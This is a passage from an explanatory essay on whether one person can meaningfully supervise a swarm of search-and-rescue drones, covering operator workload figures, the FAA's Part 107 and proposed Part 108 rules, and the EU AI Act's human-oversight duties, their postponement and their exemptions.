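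If one operator supervises five drones and is to be busy no more than 70% of the time, each drone can take up 14% of the operator's time, or about eight and a half minutes an hour. A drone that needs a minute of help must then work acceptably for a little over six minutes before it needs help again. The seller should be able to tell a buyer how long each request for help takes and how long the drone works between requests, both measured with smoke, radio traffic and other aircraft around.

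Even good figures for foam drones would not apply to a search, because a foam drone's main task ends when it drops its load in the right place, while each search drone keeps producing flags that someone has to judge.

The Uber crash is another reason for caution about replacing several pilots with one supervisor. A second person in the car might have noticed that the driver was looking at a phone. When one supervisor replaces five pilots, a lapse that would usually have affected one aircraft affects all five.

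### One pilot, one drone

In the United States, aviation rules are the main legal limit on this kind of staffing. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small drones, nobody may pilot more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. The same limit applies to visual observers, who help the pilot keep an aircraft in sight. A fire department can instead fly as a public agency under an FAA certificate, which sets its own conditions. The FAA also has a fast-track process for emergencies.

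If the night search took place under the ordinary rules, the 24 drones in the air would need 24 pilots. Each drone would have somebody watching it, which would remove most of the waiting that reduced fan-out in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. This would give people real control over flight, and Part 107 also makes a remote pilot in command directly responsible for each flight.

The rule helps the commander much less. A pilot can keep a drone safely away from trees and helicopters without knowing that its detector misses people under branches. The 24 pilots would also have to report through several team leaders, each of whom might change "possible casualty" to "casualty".

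A waiver removes the one-to-one limit but doesn't fill that gap. The applicant has to satisfy the FAA that the flights will be safe, not that one person can judge 288 flags in two hours. A brigade could therefore hold a valid waiver for a swarm that its supervisor can fly safely but can't use well.

### Flights beyond sight

Part 107 also requires the pilot or observers to keep the drone in view. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this is a serious limitation in disasters, when the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles. Most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly farther.

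In August 2025, almost a year late, the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, to make these flights routine. It must by law issue the final version by 7 December 2026. On 3 December the White House office that reviews regulations was still examining the rule, which it had received in July, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. AirData, which sells software for drone fleets, expects the rule to take effect one or two months after publication and full implementation to take about another year.

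Part 107 is written for individual pilots, whereas Part 108, proposed in 2025, is meant for organisations. Part 108 would cover aircraft of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), compared with 55 pounds now. An organisation would appoint an operations supervisor, who would have overall responsibility, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft.

This could improve control or merely change who is blamed after an accident, depending on what the final rule requires the operations supervisor to know and do. A supervisor who knows the drones' limits and can restrict their use would meet the tracing condition, but one who just signs the paperwork and relies on the manufacturer's figures would not.

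The proposal would also require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened the consultation on this point in January 2026. A later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

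Right of way would only partly solve the traffic problem that troubled pilots in Oregon State's simulated wildfire. The drones would still have to give way to a helicopter that broadcasts its position. A helicopter that doesn't broadcast would have to give way to the drones, but its pilot may be unable to see such small aircraft in smoke or darkness, so the swarm's supervisor might still have to act first.

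### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act addresses supervision more directly. It classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including evaluating emergency calls, dispatching or prioritising police, fire and medical services, and triaging emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

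These requirements go well beyond naming an overseer. They cover much of the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require, and by mentioning automation bias, the Act at least allows for errors in an overseer's judgement. But the Act does not limit the number of alerts or machines per person, or require tests of whether overseers catch errors. A supervisor who has a stop button and a training certificate but receives a new flag every 25 seconds might satisfy the wording without having enough time to oversee the machines.

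The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already in service by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public fire service that installed a dispatch system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duty applied.

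The delay is partly due to missing technical standards, which developers could follow to show that they comply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

It is less certain whether the duty will ever apply to a sensing swarm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a very similar system, which combines data from responders, autonomous robots or drones, and other sensors to show an on-site commander where casualties are and, for instance, their body temperature. The Commission places this system within the emergency category but exempts it from the high-risk rules because it only arranges factual information and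 does not evaluate it to set priorities.

| What the software does | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords | Outside the emergency category |
| Forecasts how a wildfire might spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside the emergency category |
| Combines drone and sensor data on a commander's display | In the category but exempt |
| Interprets flood or fire risk to help place crews in advance | In the category but exempt |
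| Recommends how to allocate staff to a wildfire | High-risk |
| Sends crews to a wildfire automatically | High-risk |

The exemption makes sense for a thermometer reading on a map. It fits the display in the night search poorly, because the 45% marker and the green square are both estimates. If the software also ranks the flags and nobody has time to open the lower ones, it is setting priorities in practice. A brigade could therefore use a system for dispatching even if its developer calls it a display.

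The draft is also inconsistent about human checks. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, its general principle is that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk. The wildfire example follows this principle, treating software that recommends where to send staff as high-risk even though people make the decision. But the European Commission exempts the tool for placing crews in advance, partly because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its output. Promising human checks could therefore help exempt a system from the rules meant to make those checks work.

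A weaker duty already applies to organisations that use AI, whether or not the system is high-risk. From February 2025, they had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support its development. A brigade could meet this duty with a general course on AI, and its supervisors might still start the night search without knowing how often the drones miss a person under trees.
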